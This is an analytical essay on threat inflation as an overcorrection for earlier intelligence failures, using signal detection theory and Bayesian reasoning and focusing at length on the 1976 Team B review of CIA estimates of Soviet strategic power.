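# Threat inflation as overcorrection for failures of imagination, from Team B to Iraq WMD

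## What is threat inflation, and how can the remedy for a missed threat cause it?

Threat inflation means stating a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports. The term is used mostly in the study of foreign policy, where governments have to judge the weapons and intentions of rivals who hide both. The opposite mistake is failing to warn of a real danger. This can happen through a failure of imagination, when officials miss a threat because nobody seriously considered that it could take that form. Governments that have missed a threat often change how they look for the next one. If that change causes them to inflate threats, they have overcorrected.

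Four American episodes could be described that way. In 1976 a panel of outside critics, Team B, reviewed the CIA's estimates of Soviet power. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld reassessed the threat from ballistic missiles. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney followed a "one percent doctrine," according to the journalist Ron Suskind. In 2002 U.S. intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. People who assess dangerous capabilities in AI systems now run the same risks of missing a danger or overstating one.

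The 2002 judgment was a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment by the US intelligence agencies that records dissents. The Congressional Research Service, in *Intelligence Estimates*, ranks NIEs as the agencies' highest and most formal strategic analysis. Their wording matters a good deal because they are forward-looking and deal in likelihoods.

### Inflated warnings and mistaken ones

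Threat inflation means warning of a threat with more confidence than the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not the warning proves right. A forecaster who gives a coup a 20% chance has not exaggerated just because no coup comes. If the forecaster had no grounds for that much confidence, the warning was inflated even if the coup happens.

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann, in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), gave four signs that distinguish threat inflation from ordinary caution, and any one is enough. First, officials make claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible. Second, they repeatedly assert the worst case on largely unrelated factual questions. Third, they hold alarming intelligence to a lower standard than reassuring intelligence. Fourth, they argue in a circle, citing a ruler's hostile intentions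 as proof that he has weapons and the weapons as proof of his intentions.

The repeated worst case is the most useful of these to a historian, because identifying it does not require knowing what anyone was thinking. If analysts are as likely to err low as high on each of five unrelated questions, they will err high on all five only one time in 32. Kaufmann considers such a pattern unlikely to result from disinterested analysis, but an agency that had honestly resolved never to underestimate an enemy again would also lean high on every question.

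The economist Thomas Schelling gave a classic description of failures of imagination in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), where he wrote that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency nobody has studied looks strange, so it seems unlikely, and so nobody studies it. The 9/11 Commission later listed imagination first among the four kinds of failure it found. Planners can break Schelling's circle by studying the contingency, and they don't have to conclude that it is likely.

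### Three changes that a remedy can make

Suppose an agency discovers that a country has hidden a weapons program inside a fertilizer plant, where no analyst had thought to look. Analysts can add fertilizer plants to the list of places where a program might be. They can also judge each suspect plant more likely to hide one, and the government can start to act on suspicions it would not have acted on before. Remedies for a missed threat tend to combine these three changes without distinguishing them, though only the first widens analysts' imagination.

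Adding a possibility to the list requires only that it could happen, but raising its probability requires evidence. The discovery of one hidden program is evidence of a sort, so some increase is reasonable. How much depends on how many fertilizer plants exist and how many of them inspectors have already visited without finding anything. If analysts had already set aside some probability for "a hiding place we have not thought of," they should take the fertilizer plants' share from that reserve, and their estimate that the country has a program somewhere need not change. If they had set nothing aside, that estimate should rise.

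Acting on weaker evidence requires an argument about costs. If acting costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of the threat exceeds C/L. A government that faces a loss fifty times the cost of prevention should act on a 2% chance. If it learns that the loss would be worse than it thought, it may rightly act on a lower probability, but the calculation gives it no reason to change its 2% estimate.

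In practice, people do alter probability estimates. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) lists the "I-made-the-right-mistake" defense among the usual objections to grading analysts on accuracy. According to this defense, underestimating an enemy does far more harm than overestimating him, so an analyst may reasonably inflate the probability of the graver outcome if nothing else will bring about the right policy. The premise about harm is often true. But a reader who receives the inflated figure and also knows the stakes are high will count the stakes twice, with no way of finding out.

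Vague wording can allow the same slide to happen unintentionally. A worst-case estimate describes what an adversary could do, not what he will probably do, and it usually uses the word "could". McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, searched the unclassified NIEs of several recent years. Each had a standard page with a scale of terms from "remote" to "almost certainly", but the judgments seldom used those terms and relied much more on words such as "could". A reader may take "could" to mean a 20% chance or an 80% one. An analyst who has only added possibilities can therefore leave a minister believing that the probabilities have risen.

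### Thresholds and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which grew out of wartime work on spotting aircraft by radar, distinguishes an observer's warning threshold from their discrimination. The warning threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a threat. Discrimination is how well the observer tells real threats from apparent ones, wherever the threshold is set. Together they determine how often each of four outcomes occurs: a hit, a miss, a false alarm, or silence when nothing is there. As the National Research Council explains in *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), two people with the same evidence may disagree because one understands the situation better, or only because one is readier to warn.

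In a hypothetical set of 1,000 suspected weapons programs, 50 are real. Analysts score the evidence on each. The scores for real and nonexistent programs follow bell curves with the same spread, but the average for real programs is one standard deviation higher. The curves overlap heavily, so many nonexistent programs score higher than many real ones.

| Threshold | Distance between the averages | Real programs found | Real programs missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are right |
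|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deviation above the "unreal" average | 1 | 25 | 25 | 151 | 14% |
| At the "unreal" average | 1 | 42 | 8 | 475 | 8% |
| One deviation above the "unreal" average | 2 | 42 | 8 | 151 | 22% |

At the higher threshold, the agency finds 25 of the 50 real programs and raises about 151 false alarms. Suppose that one of the 25 misses turns into a scandal, and the agency lowers its threshold to the average score of an unreal program. It now finds 42 real programs but raises 475 false alarms. The 17 extra hits come with 324 extra false alarms, or about 19 for each. In the last row, the agency keeps the higher threshold and doubles the distance between the curves, perhaps with a new source or a better test. It again finds 42 real programs, but with about 151 false alarms.

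The standard measure of discrimination, d′ (read "d prime"), makes the point compactly:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance along the bell curve. In the first row d′ is 0 − (−1) = 1, and in the second it is 1 − 0 = 1, so the agency that lowered its threshold is no better at telling real programs from unreal ones, though it catches many more of the real ones. In the third row d′ is 1 − (−1) = 2.

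The lower threshold can still be the right choice. A government that would accept 19 false alarms to avoid one miss should be content with the trade, and for some weapons that preference is reasonable. But lowering the threshold changes what a warning means. The weakest case that triggers an alarm has about an 8% chance of being real at the higher threshold and about a 3% chance at the lower one. An agency can report the weaker case as a 3% possibility without inflating the threat, but it inflates the threat if it uses language it previously reserved for stronger cases.

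Even a good detector also produces many false alarms when real threats are rare. McClelland gives the example of a drug test that catches 95% of users and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Among 1,000 employees of whom 20 use drugs, it flags 19 users and 49 innocent people, so only 28% of positive results are correct. A longer list of possible threats adds false alarms for the same reason. If the agency in the worked example adds 1,000 more exotic suspects, only five of them real, and leaves its threshold one standard deviation up, it gains two or three hits and about 158 false alarms. The National Research Council's general rule is that analysts should predict a very unlikely event only when the signal is very strong or there is a very strong need not to miss it. An agency that considers more possibilities should therefore ask for more evidence about each new one, but after a scandal it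 is under pressure to ask for less.

### The cycle of blame

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), use this theory to explain how one error might lead to its opposite. When critics attack an agency for a miss, the agency lowers its threshold. False alarms follow, and it gets a reputation for crying wolf. To shed that reputation, it raises the threshold again and accepts a greater risk of another miss. Tetlock and Mellers call this the beta-shift cycle, after the theory's symbol for the threshold, and call its political side "accountability ping-pong".

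The cycle depends on critics treating unavoidable errors as negligence, and two well-documented biases lead them to do so. People who learn that an event has happened exaggerate how well they foresaw it, and people judge a decision more by its outcome than by how carefully someone made it. In the first row of the table, a faultless agency misses 25 programs. Once any of them comes to light, the clues look obvious and the failure to warn looks inexcusable. Pressure on analysts cannot eliminate errors where the curves overlap. In their other paper, Tetlock and Mellers conclude that a system of accountability can only change the mix of errors unless it changes what information analysts have or how they process it.

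Blame also makes the cycle hard to observe. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers argue that agencies punished for both kinds of error have good reason to hedge their estimates so heavily that nobody can prove them wrong. They want forecasts scored partly for this reason. Hedged estimates also hide whether analysts have changed their beliefs or only what they are willing to say.

There is less evidence for the cycle than its neatness suggests. Tetlock and Mellers call their curves of agency performance purely speculative, because nobody has measured where the agencies lie on them. Laboratory experiments give firmer evidence that people shift their thresholds when the relative penalties for misses and false alarms change. McClelland thinks it reasonable to speculate that a well-publicized mistake does the same to intelligence agencies, and offers two pairs of cases. The first is September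 11 followed by Iraq, and the second comes from the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet that the crew of the USS *Stark* had tracked and not judged hostile fired two missiles into the ship, killing 37 sailors. In July 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Both pairs fit the cycle, but two pairs picked for their fit cannot rule out chance, which will sometimes produce a false alarm after a miss when people make many hard decisions.

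McClelland complicates the simple version of the cycle by pointing out that different offices learn different lessons. Terrorism analysts learned that missing an attack brings more blame than raising many false alarms, while analysts of weapons programs learned from Iraq to fear exaggeration. An intelligence community may therefore not have a single alarm threshold that swings back and forth.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts (1978) argued that many sources of intelligence failure are dilemmas with no cure, and that the most commonly proposed remedies, including worst-case analysis and devil's advocacy, are either impractical or create new problems while solving old ones. This supports the idea of overcorrection. But he also listed the atrophy of reforms among the reasons that failures recur. A reform that people no longer follow cannot keep causing errors, so anyone who traces a mistake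 to a remedy adopted many years earlier has to show that it was still in use.

### What an empty search implies

A remedy can also change how analysts interpret an absence of evidence. After an adversary has successfully hidden something, analysts may be tempted to treat a search that finds nothing as a sign of good hiding. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when that inference is justified.

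Say that analysts give a country a 10% chance of having a secret program, and that a search would detect a real program 40% of the time and never reports one that is not there. The search finds nothing. A real program would produce that result with probability 0.6, and the absence of a program with probability 1. So:

P(program | nothing found) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.0625

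The probability has dropped from 10% to about 6%. The drop is small because the search was weak. A second, independent search that also found nothing would lower it to just under 4%.

The better the country is at concealment, the less likely a search is to detect a program, and the less an empty search proves. If no search could find the program, the probability stays at 10%. Skill at hiding can therefore make an empty search worthless as reassurance, but that skill alone cannot make it evidence of guilt. An empty search raises the probability only if it is more likely with a program than without one. That would be the case if inspectors found ambiguous traces at 30% of innocent sites, while a guilty government scrubbed its sites so thoroughly that they found traces at only 10%. A spotless site would then raise the probability from 10% to 12.5%. An analyst who wants to argue this way needs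 some idea of what innocent sites look like.

The analyst's starting probability also matters. Reversing the burden of proof means assuming that a threat exists until evidence shows that it does not, which in Bayesian terms resembles starting with a very high probability. From 90%, the same empty search lowers the probability only to 84%, and it takes five independent empty searches to bring it below 50%. Analysts can therefore update correctly at every step and still report that a program probably exists after four searches have failed to find it. Their error, if there is one, lies in the initial 90%, so the question is what evidence supported that figure.

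### A test for overcorrection

Calling an episode of threat inflation an overcorrection means claiming that the remedy for an earlier missed threat caused it, which the order of events alone cannot establish. The term applies only if the episode meets five conditions.

1. Assessors had earlier missed or understated a real threat. If the earlier estimate was sound, the later error may still be threat inflation, but it corrected nothing.
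2. The people who designed the remedy cited that miss as their reason. Memoranda, terms of reference and testimony can show this; a short interval between two events cannot.
3. The remedy changed the rules of evidence: how much analysts required before warning, who carried the burden of proof, or what they made of silence. A longer list of possibilities does not meet this condition, and neither does a new source of information.
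4. The next assessment erred in the other direction, and overstated what the evidence of the time supported.
5. No rival explanation accounts for the error better.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy because there are several rival explanations. Kaufmann holds that senior officials in the Iraq debate had already decided what to do and picked the intelligence that supported it. On that account, the memory of an earlier surprise helped to sell the claims but had little to do with producing them. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that American power concentrates the benefits of an expansive foreign policy on groups that then inflate threats to promote themselves, while it spreads the costs so widely that few people organize in opposition. Such groups would inflate threats whether or not anyone had recently missed one.

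A third rival explanation is that people have a standing tendency to say yes to the claims they are asked to judge. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 national security officials of over forty countries, all NATO members or partners. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time. To test whether the errors leaned one way, he randomly assigned officials one of two opposite versions of the same question, such as whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS or the reverse. The average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, but they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% on 244 of 280 questions. Friedman suggests that this leaning toward false positives may contribute to threat inflation, which he defines as attaching excessive certainty to ambiguous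 claims.

These were quick survey answers, not finished intelligence, and Friedman himself cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts who had been too cautious. Still, if officials overrate whatever hypothesis someone puts in front of them, they will overstate some threats after a missed threat, as they would at any other time. Blaming the remedy therefore requires evidence that assessors overstated threats more after it than before, or that they overstated them on the specific points where the remedy had changed the rules.

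## Did Team B correct an underestimate of Soviet power or create an overestimate?

By the time Team B met in 1976, U.S. intelligence agencies had first predicted far too many Soviet missiles and then far too few. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* compares the declassified National Intelligence Estimates with the forces the Soviet Union later built. Garthoff had worked on estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s, and in 1978 he published a critique of the kind of reasoning Team B used, so he judges the panel as an opponent. But his figures come largely from the estimates themselves and from the CIA's 1989 review of their accuracy.

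### Two errors in opposite directions

The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. In December, U.S. analysts estimated that the Soviets could have up to 500 ICBMs by the middle of 1961, but they had only four by then. Fear of a "missile gap" lasted until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that Soviet leaders had decided to wait for a better missile before deploying many. Within two years the forecasts were too low, and they remained so for the rest of the decade.

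| NIE issued | Soviet ICBMs forecast | By | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 | mid-1961 | 4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 | mid-1964 | about 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 | mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |

In the missile-gap years, analysts had little information and made worst-case assumptions, which they considered prudent. One dispute from that period foreshadows Team B. Soviet engineers stopped testing their ICBM for a long stretch of 1958 and 1959. Analysts at the CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly thought the missile had run into problems. Air Force analysts thought the pause meant that the missile worked and that the Soviet Union was already deploying it.

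Satellites ended most of that uncertainty. By the mid-1960s analysts could count the missiles in place, and their forecasts for the next year or two were good. Their longer-range forecasts were too low because they assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. In the 1964 NIE they wrote that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the American total, and no agency dissented. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted to deter an attack, yet had already decided to build more than 1,000 ICBMs. The swing from high to low forecasts fits the cycle of blame that Tetlock and Mellers describe, but Garthoff attributes the low forecasts to the analysts' assumption about Soviet aims and does not connect them with embarrassment over the missile gap.

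In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, husband of Roberta Wohlstetter, drew public attention in *Foreign Policy* to the run of low forecasts. Two years later the agencies discovered another underestimate. According to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), a source who had examined the Soviet military budget for 1970 showed that it was twice the U.S. estimate for that year, and the agencies concluded that their estimates had been too low by about as much for a decade or more.

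That discovery concerned the cost of Soviet weapons more than their number, though it looked like proof of a hidden buildup. Satellites could count many of the weapons. If the same missiles had cost twice as much as analysts thought, then defense was also a heavier burden on the Soviet economy. Team B inferred that Soviet leaders would spend almost any amount on arms, but one could as easily have inferred that they had stronger reasons to economize.

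The official forecasts had also changed by then. In 1969 analysts accepted that the Soviet Union wanted at least rough parity with the United States, and by 1973 they thought it would seek a margin of superiority if it could. From 1970 they tended to overestimate the number of Soviet warheads, though the real figure stayed within their range. Team B itself acknowledged that the NIEs had become more realistic in the previous two years. On missile numbers, the panel set out to correct an error the estimators had already stopped making. It had a better case about Soviet purposes, which the NIEs treated briefly and with little supporting analysis.

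### A panel chosen for its views

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House, believed that the NIEs were underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman, George Anderson, a retired admiral, proposed a competitive analysis to President Gerald Ford. William Colby, then Director of Central Intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the agencies' chiefs and suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and asked again in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recounted in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978).

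Of the three panels that worked that year, one studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied the quality of Soviet air defenses, and the third studied Soviet objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the third panel. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it, and its advisers included Paul Nitze, a former senior Pentagon official and arms negotiator, and Paul Wolfowitz, who worked at the government's arms control agency.

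Pipes and his colleagues wrote that the organizers had deliberately picked people known to take a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The organizers asked the panel whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and therefore more threatening, than the NIEs allowed. If so, the panel was to explain why the NIEs had gone wrong. Team B had twelve weeks, which its members called clearly insufficient.

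Asking whether someone can make a good case for a conclusion is a reasonable way to widen the range of possibilities. But it does little to show which conclusion is probable, because skilled advocates can use ambiguous evidence to make good cases for several incompatible ones. Judging probability requires someone to weigh the opposing cases, and this hardly happened on Soviet objectives. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found little give-and-take on the broader issues, and faulted the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate Team B's prestigious and articulate members. It also complained that the Team B panel had spent much of its effort criticizing old NIEs when it was supposed to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 NIE.

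The committee concluded that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the outcome. Three senators added separate views, and two of them defended the panel. Daniel Patrick Moynihan argued that an inquiry into why past estimates had misled their readers should employ people who had disagreed with those estimates. He wrote that a similar panel in 1962 might have consisted of analysts who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop objected that the committee had not tried to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, and that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate while ignoring its accuracy. Gary Hart thought the exercise was camouflage for a political effort to make the NIE bleaker.

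Moynihan's comparison is good, but it also shows a problem the board overlooked. A team of missile-gap skeptics would have been right in 1962 and probably wrong in 1964, because the skepticism that corrected the high forecasts would also have led the team to favor forecasts that were too low. A panel chosen because it disagreed with past estimates can explain an old error without being any better at making the next estimate.

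The committee called the idea of outside reviews legitimate and recommended more of them, provided the reviewers represented a broad range of expert opinion and whoever commissioned them supervised the procedure more strictly. It warned against panels with a single perspective, "hard" or "soft". It also wanted estimates to set out disagreements, with the assumptions and evidence behind them, and to note where a judgment had changed since the last estimate. Noting those changes would have let readers see whether a more alarming NIE was based on new facts or on a different interpretation of existing ones.

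### Claims and outcomes

Team B's central charge was that the NIEs relied on "mirror-imaging", the assumption that Soviet leaders reasoned as American leaders would in their place. Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, so analysts assumed that Soviet planners did too. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war and were seeking the forces to do it. It thought they might well expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

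Most of the outcomes in the table below come from Garthoff. Those for missile accuracy come from *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008), which draws on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the Soviet defense industry. Accuracy here means circular error probable, the radius within which half of a missile's warheads should land.

| Subject | What Team B wrote in 1976 | What happened |
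|---|---|---|
| Backfire bomber | Perhaps 500 built by early 1984, able to reach the United States | 235 by 1984, deployed for use in Europe and Asia |
| Missile accuracy | The NIEs had underestimated Soviet progress | About 650–700 meters for the main missiles first deployed in 1974 and 1975; the official estimate was about 470 |
| Mobile missile defense | Mobile components, combined with existing air defenses, "could produce" a significant capability | No mobile system deployed |
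| Civil defense | If efforts continued, the Soviet Union would hold its casualties in a nuclear war to an acceptable level | By 1980 the CIA expected 40 million immediate casualties, 15 million of them deaths, even with full sheltering and evacuation |
| Economic limits | Civilian needs had not constrained strategic forces and were unlikely to | Military spending grew about 2% a year after 1976, and weapons purchases hardly grew at all |

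The Backfire forecast is the clearest failure because it has a number and a date. The row on missile defense is less clear. Garthoff writes that Team B estimated that the Soviet Union would field a mobile system, but Team B wrote only that the parts could produce a significant capability. Read literally, that sentence was not a forecast, so the absence of a system did not refute it. But Team B was arguing that the NIEs had played down the threat, and in that context a reader would naturally take the sentence as a reason to expect a system.

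Team B was sometimes closer to the facts than the results suggest. It criticized the NIE for suggesting that the Soviet Union would keep its SS-16 program small. The SS-16 was a mobile ICBM that shared its first two stages with a shorter-range missile, the SS-20, and Team B warned that the Soviet Union could convert SS-20s by adding a third stage. The Soviet Union converted none and, according to Garthoff, never deployed the SS-16. But Podvig found that Soviet planners in the mid-1970s intended to deploy about 260 SS-16s by 1985. The Soviets considered the missile unsatisfactory and agreed to give it up in arms control talks. Team B therefore judged Soviet plans for the SS-16 better than its critics allow, although the official analysts came closer to predicting what happened.

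The panel's economic argument may also have been partly right. The official analysts of 1976 shared part of its error, since they kept estimating that Soviet military spending was growing by 4 or 5% a year until the CIA revised the figure in 1982. Podvig attributes the buildup mainly to the inertia of the Soviet arms industry and thinks internal factors limited its scale. If he is right, Team B had reason to doubt that Soviet leaders would cut missiles to raise living standards. Its mistake was to conclude that almost nothing except technology and factory capacity would limit the missile program.

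Garthoff concludes that virtually all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong, and that the errors always overstated the danger. Team B examined ten subjects and found that the NIEs had minimized the threat on every one. Both lists prove less than they seem to, because Team B picked subjects on which it thought the NIEs too complacent, and Garthoff picked points on which he thought Team B wrong. Such selection could produce the one-sided records that Kaufmann's test of the repeated worst case would treat as suspicious. The individual forecasts are better evidence, and most of those that could be checked were too high.

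### The missing anti-submarine system

The most revealing passage in Team B's report concerns American nuclear missile submarines, the part of the U.S. deterrent that the Soviet Union had most trouble finding. The 1975 NIE judged that the Soviets had little potential for finding and tracking these submarines in the open ocean over the next ten years. Team B thought this judgment was much too confident.

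Soviet researchers were spending heavily on "non-acoustic" detection, which looks for a submarine's magnetic effects or the disturbance it leaves in the water instead of listening for its engines. American analysts did not fully understand these technologies. Given the scale of the Soviet effort, Team B wrote, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand." The panel then suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some systems and would deploy more within a few years. From this, it concluded that forecasting no success would be imprudent and illogical.

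Team B did not consider the most ordinary explanation for a missing system, that the research had not worked. It also treated the lack of any sighting as evidence for a deployed system. By Bayes' rule, the lack of sightings should have lowered the probability of a deployed system or left it unchanged, and the passage does not explain how that probability could have risen.

The size of the research effort was evidence that the Soviet Union wanted such a system. But Team B took it to show both that Soviet leaders were determined to succeed and that they should have succeeded by then, so it interpreted the missing result as a sign of concealment. With this reasoning, Team B could infer a danger whether or not anyone saw the system. Air Force analysts had interpreted the pause in Soviet missile tests the same way in 1958 and 1959.

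Part of Team B's argument holds up without the inference from absence. The analysts had gaps in their knowledge, and a ten-year forecast about poorly understood physics should leave room for surprise. Team B was right that the probability of a Soviet success was not zero. It also asked for a full review by scientists with no stake in the outcome, which was the right way to estimate that probability. Its mistake was to fill the gaps by suggesting that the weapon might already exist, and no such threat appeared.

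### What the panel got right

In later replies to his critics, including a 1986 essay in *Commentary*, Pipes maintained that the panel's subject had been Soviet strategy, not the number of Soviet weapons. He thought the panel had been right that Soviet planners rejected the American idea of mutual assured destruction, under which each side deters the other because neither could survive a war. This is a fair defense of the sections on doctrine, but a weaker one of the ten papers on specific programs, which the panel offered as evidence for its view of Soviet aims.

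The intelligence agencies accepted part of the criticism. In February 1977, after going back over the estimates since 1960, staff who reviewed the estimates for the Director of Central Intelligence drafted CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). They found the charge of mirror-imaging "sustained". Soviet leaders had toyed with assured destruction under Nikita Khrushchev but dropped it in the mid-1960s, and analysts might have expected a larger missile force if they had paid more attention to Soviet military writings. The reviewers also agreed that the estimates rarely examined how different weapons programs fitted together.

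They were much less impressed by Team B's alternative to the official view, which they called "asserted, not documented" and found short of well-referenced support. They rejected the charge of mirror-imaging on anti-submarine warfare altogether, saying that analysts had discussed the differences between Soviet and American approaches and had reached their conclusion by analysis. The reviewers belonged to the organization under attack and had an interest in defending it, but they conceded enough damaging points to make their complaint about documentation credible.

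Mirror-imaging also produced errors in both directions. In 1956 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to acquire 350 to 400 tanker aircraft by 1960 or 1961, because American bombers depended on refueling in the air. It acquired about 70. They underestimated the missiles aimed at Europe and Asia, which seemed peripheral from Washington. In early 1960 they expected a force of 250 launchers, but the Soviet Union built 709. An assessor who stopped projecting American habits onto Soviet planners should therefore have raised some estimates and lowered others, but Team B raised every estimate it discussed.

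The panel's thesis about Soviet doctrine has more support than its weapons forecasts, and that support comes from interviews with former Soviet officers and officials. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) presents a study that the contractor BDM completed for the Pentagon in 1995. According to the interviews, the Soviet Union sought superiority in ICBMs, and until 1980 it kept open the option of striking first if it detected preparations for an American attack. The BDM analysts thought that U.S. officials had come to underestimate this danger.

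But the same officials said that their leaders did not believe the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war. A Defense Ministry study in 1968 showed that it would lose even if it struck first. At an exercise in 1972, briefers told the leadership that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of the country's industry. One general recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, trembled when asked to press a button, and checked that it was really an exercise. Team B had inferred from Soviet war preparations that Soviet leaders expected to survive a nuclear war. The interviews suggest that the leaders thought nobody would survive one, and that they prepared partly because they expected the United States to start it.

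Former officials have reasons to present themselves as defensive, and they were recalling events from up to three decades earlier. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not wholly persuaded by its claim that the arms industry had determined the size of the missile force. Podvig's documents help because engineers and planners wrote them at the time. They describe heavy spending on mobile missiles, early warning and guidance systems that would work after a nuclear attack, all of which are useful to a country that expects to be hit first. Soviet designers also worked in the late 1970s on a guided warhead that would have made their missiles far more accurate. A government intent on a disarming first strike would have had good reason to finish it, but the missiles deployed in those years did not carry it.

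### The window of vulnerability

Estimates of Soviet missile accuracy mattered more than any others in this period because Minuteman missiles made up most of the American ICBM force. Their 1,000 underground silos could withstand a near miss, so the Soviet Union could destroy them only with accurate warheads. In the late 1970s, many American officials came to expect a "window of vulnerability" in the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy nearly all the silos and new American missiles would not yet be ready.

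A simple formula shows how much depends on accuracy. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, and CEP is the circular error probable, the chance that one warhead destroys its target is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Suppose R is 300 meters, the attacker sends two warheads at each silo and every missile works. With a CEP of 250 meters, the attacker can expect to destroy about 86% of the silos. At 400 meters the figure drops to 54%, and at 700 meters to 22%. An intelligence estimate that is off by a couple of hundred meters can therefore change whether most of the ICBM force is expected to survive.

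U.S. analysts estimated that the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in October 1977 had a circular error probable (CEP) of 220 to 280 meters. On that basis, they reported in 1981 that a well-executed attack with two warheads per silo could destroy 75 to 80% of the Minuteman force. Podvig found from Soviet test results that the CEP was actually about 350 to 430 meters. He calculated that the Soviet Union only barely achieved the capability reported in 1981 ten years later, in 1991. U.S. analysts also overestimated the strength of Soviet silos. They thought some could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch or more, but the strongest withstood 1,500, and about 40% could withstand no more than 150.

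Even accurate missiles would not have disarmed the United States. Without Minuteman, its submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70% of the Soviet economy by value. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft made much the same point while still using the alarming accuracy figures. Analysts then revised those figures, and in the NIE for 1984 and 1985 they pushed back the date of Minuteman's vulnerability by ten years.

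### Did Team B change the official estimates?

Garthoff and Podvig disagree about how much of this to blame on Team B. Garthoff finds that Team B had little direct effect on the NIEs, though it encouraged Air Force intelligence, which already held similar views, and made some CIA statements about Soviet objectives more cautious. In the few places where later estimates appeared to follow the panel's criticisms, he attributes the change to new evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence also rejected a press report that the panel had completely reversed the 1976 NIE.

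Podvig credits the panel with more influence. He writes that its conclusions affected official estimates of Soviet intentions and cites the NIE prepared the following year, in which analysts described a Soviet goal to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war." The military services had already been arguing something similar in their dissents, so it is hard to say how much of that wording came from Team B. The change in tone did not last. In the NIE issued in March 1980, the CIA's text again described approximate parity and mutual deterrence, although the military agencies dissented.

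The accuracy estimates offer a better test because they have numbers and dates. In 1974 analysts thought the new Soviet missiles had a CEP of about 470 meters. After the accuracy panel challenged that figure, the NIEs issued from 1976 onward generally used about 400 meters. The much larger change, to between 220 and 280 meters, came after the Soviet tests that began in October 1977. Analysts had expected a more accurate generation of missiles in the early or middle 1980s. When improved missiles appeared years early, analysts apparently took them for that generation and credited them with its forecast accuracy.

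Garthoff attributes the later overestimates to better-than-expected test results, and perhaps in part to overcompensation for analysts' tendency to underestimate Soviet accuracy in the early 1970s. The two accounts are compatible if the panel caused the small change and the tests caused the large one. Podvig himself says the first revision did not fundamentally alter the picture until other developments were added.

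His archival figures raise a harder problem for the idea of overcompensation. If the missiles that the Soviet Union first deployed in 1974 and 1975 had a CEP of 650 to 700 meters, analysts who put it at 470 meters were already overestimating the missiles' accuracy. In that case there was no underestimate to correct, at least for those missiles, and the accuracy panel made the existing error worse. Garthoff relied on a CIA review from 1989, before the Soviet papers became available, which may explain the difference.

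This also complicates the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's praise for the two technical panels. The committee found their exchanges with the official analysts the most rewarding part of the exercise, with real give-and-take and a constructive contribution from the outsiders. But it was judging the procedure, and nobody in Washington in 1978 could check the conclusions against Soviet records. The panels and the analysts could have debated well and still made the same mistake, because they relied on the same limited evidence.

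It is difficult to treat Team B as the source of the overestimates in the NIEs, because they began two years before the panel met. Garthoff reports that in every year from 1974 through 1986, analysts overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernize its strategic forces. They expected 10 of 17 new or improved systems too early and only one too late. In 1975 they projected that new aircraft would replace 94% of the old heavy bombers by 1985. Newer versions of one old model accounted for about 15%, but no other replacements arrived until 1988, and then only a few.

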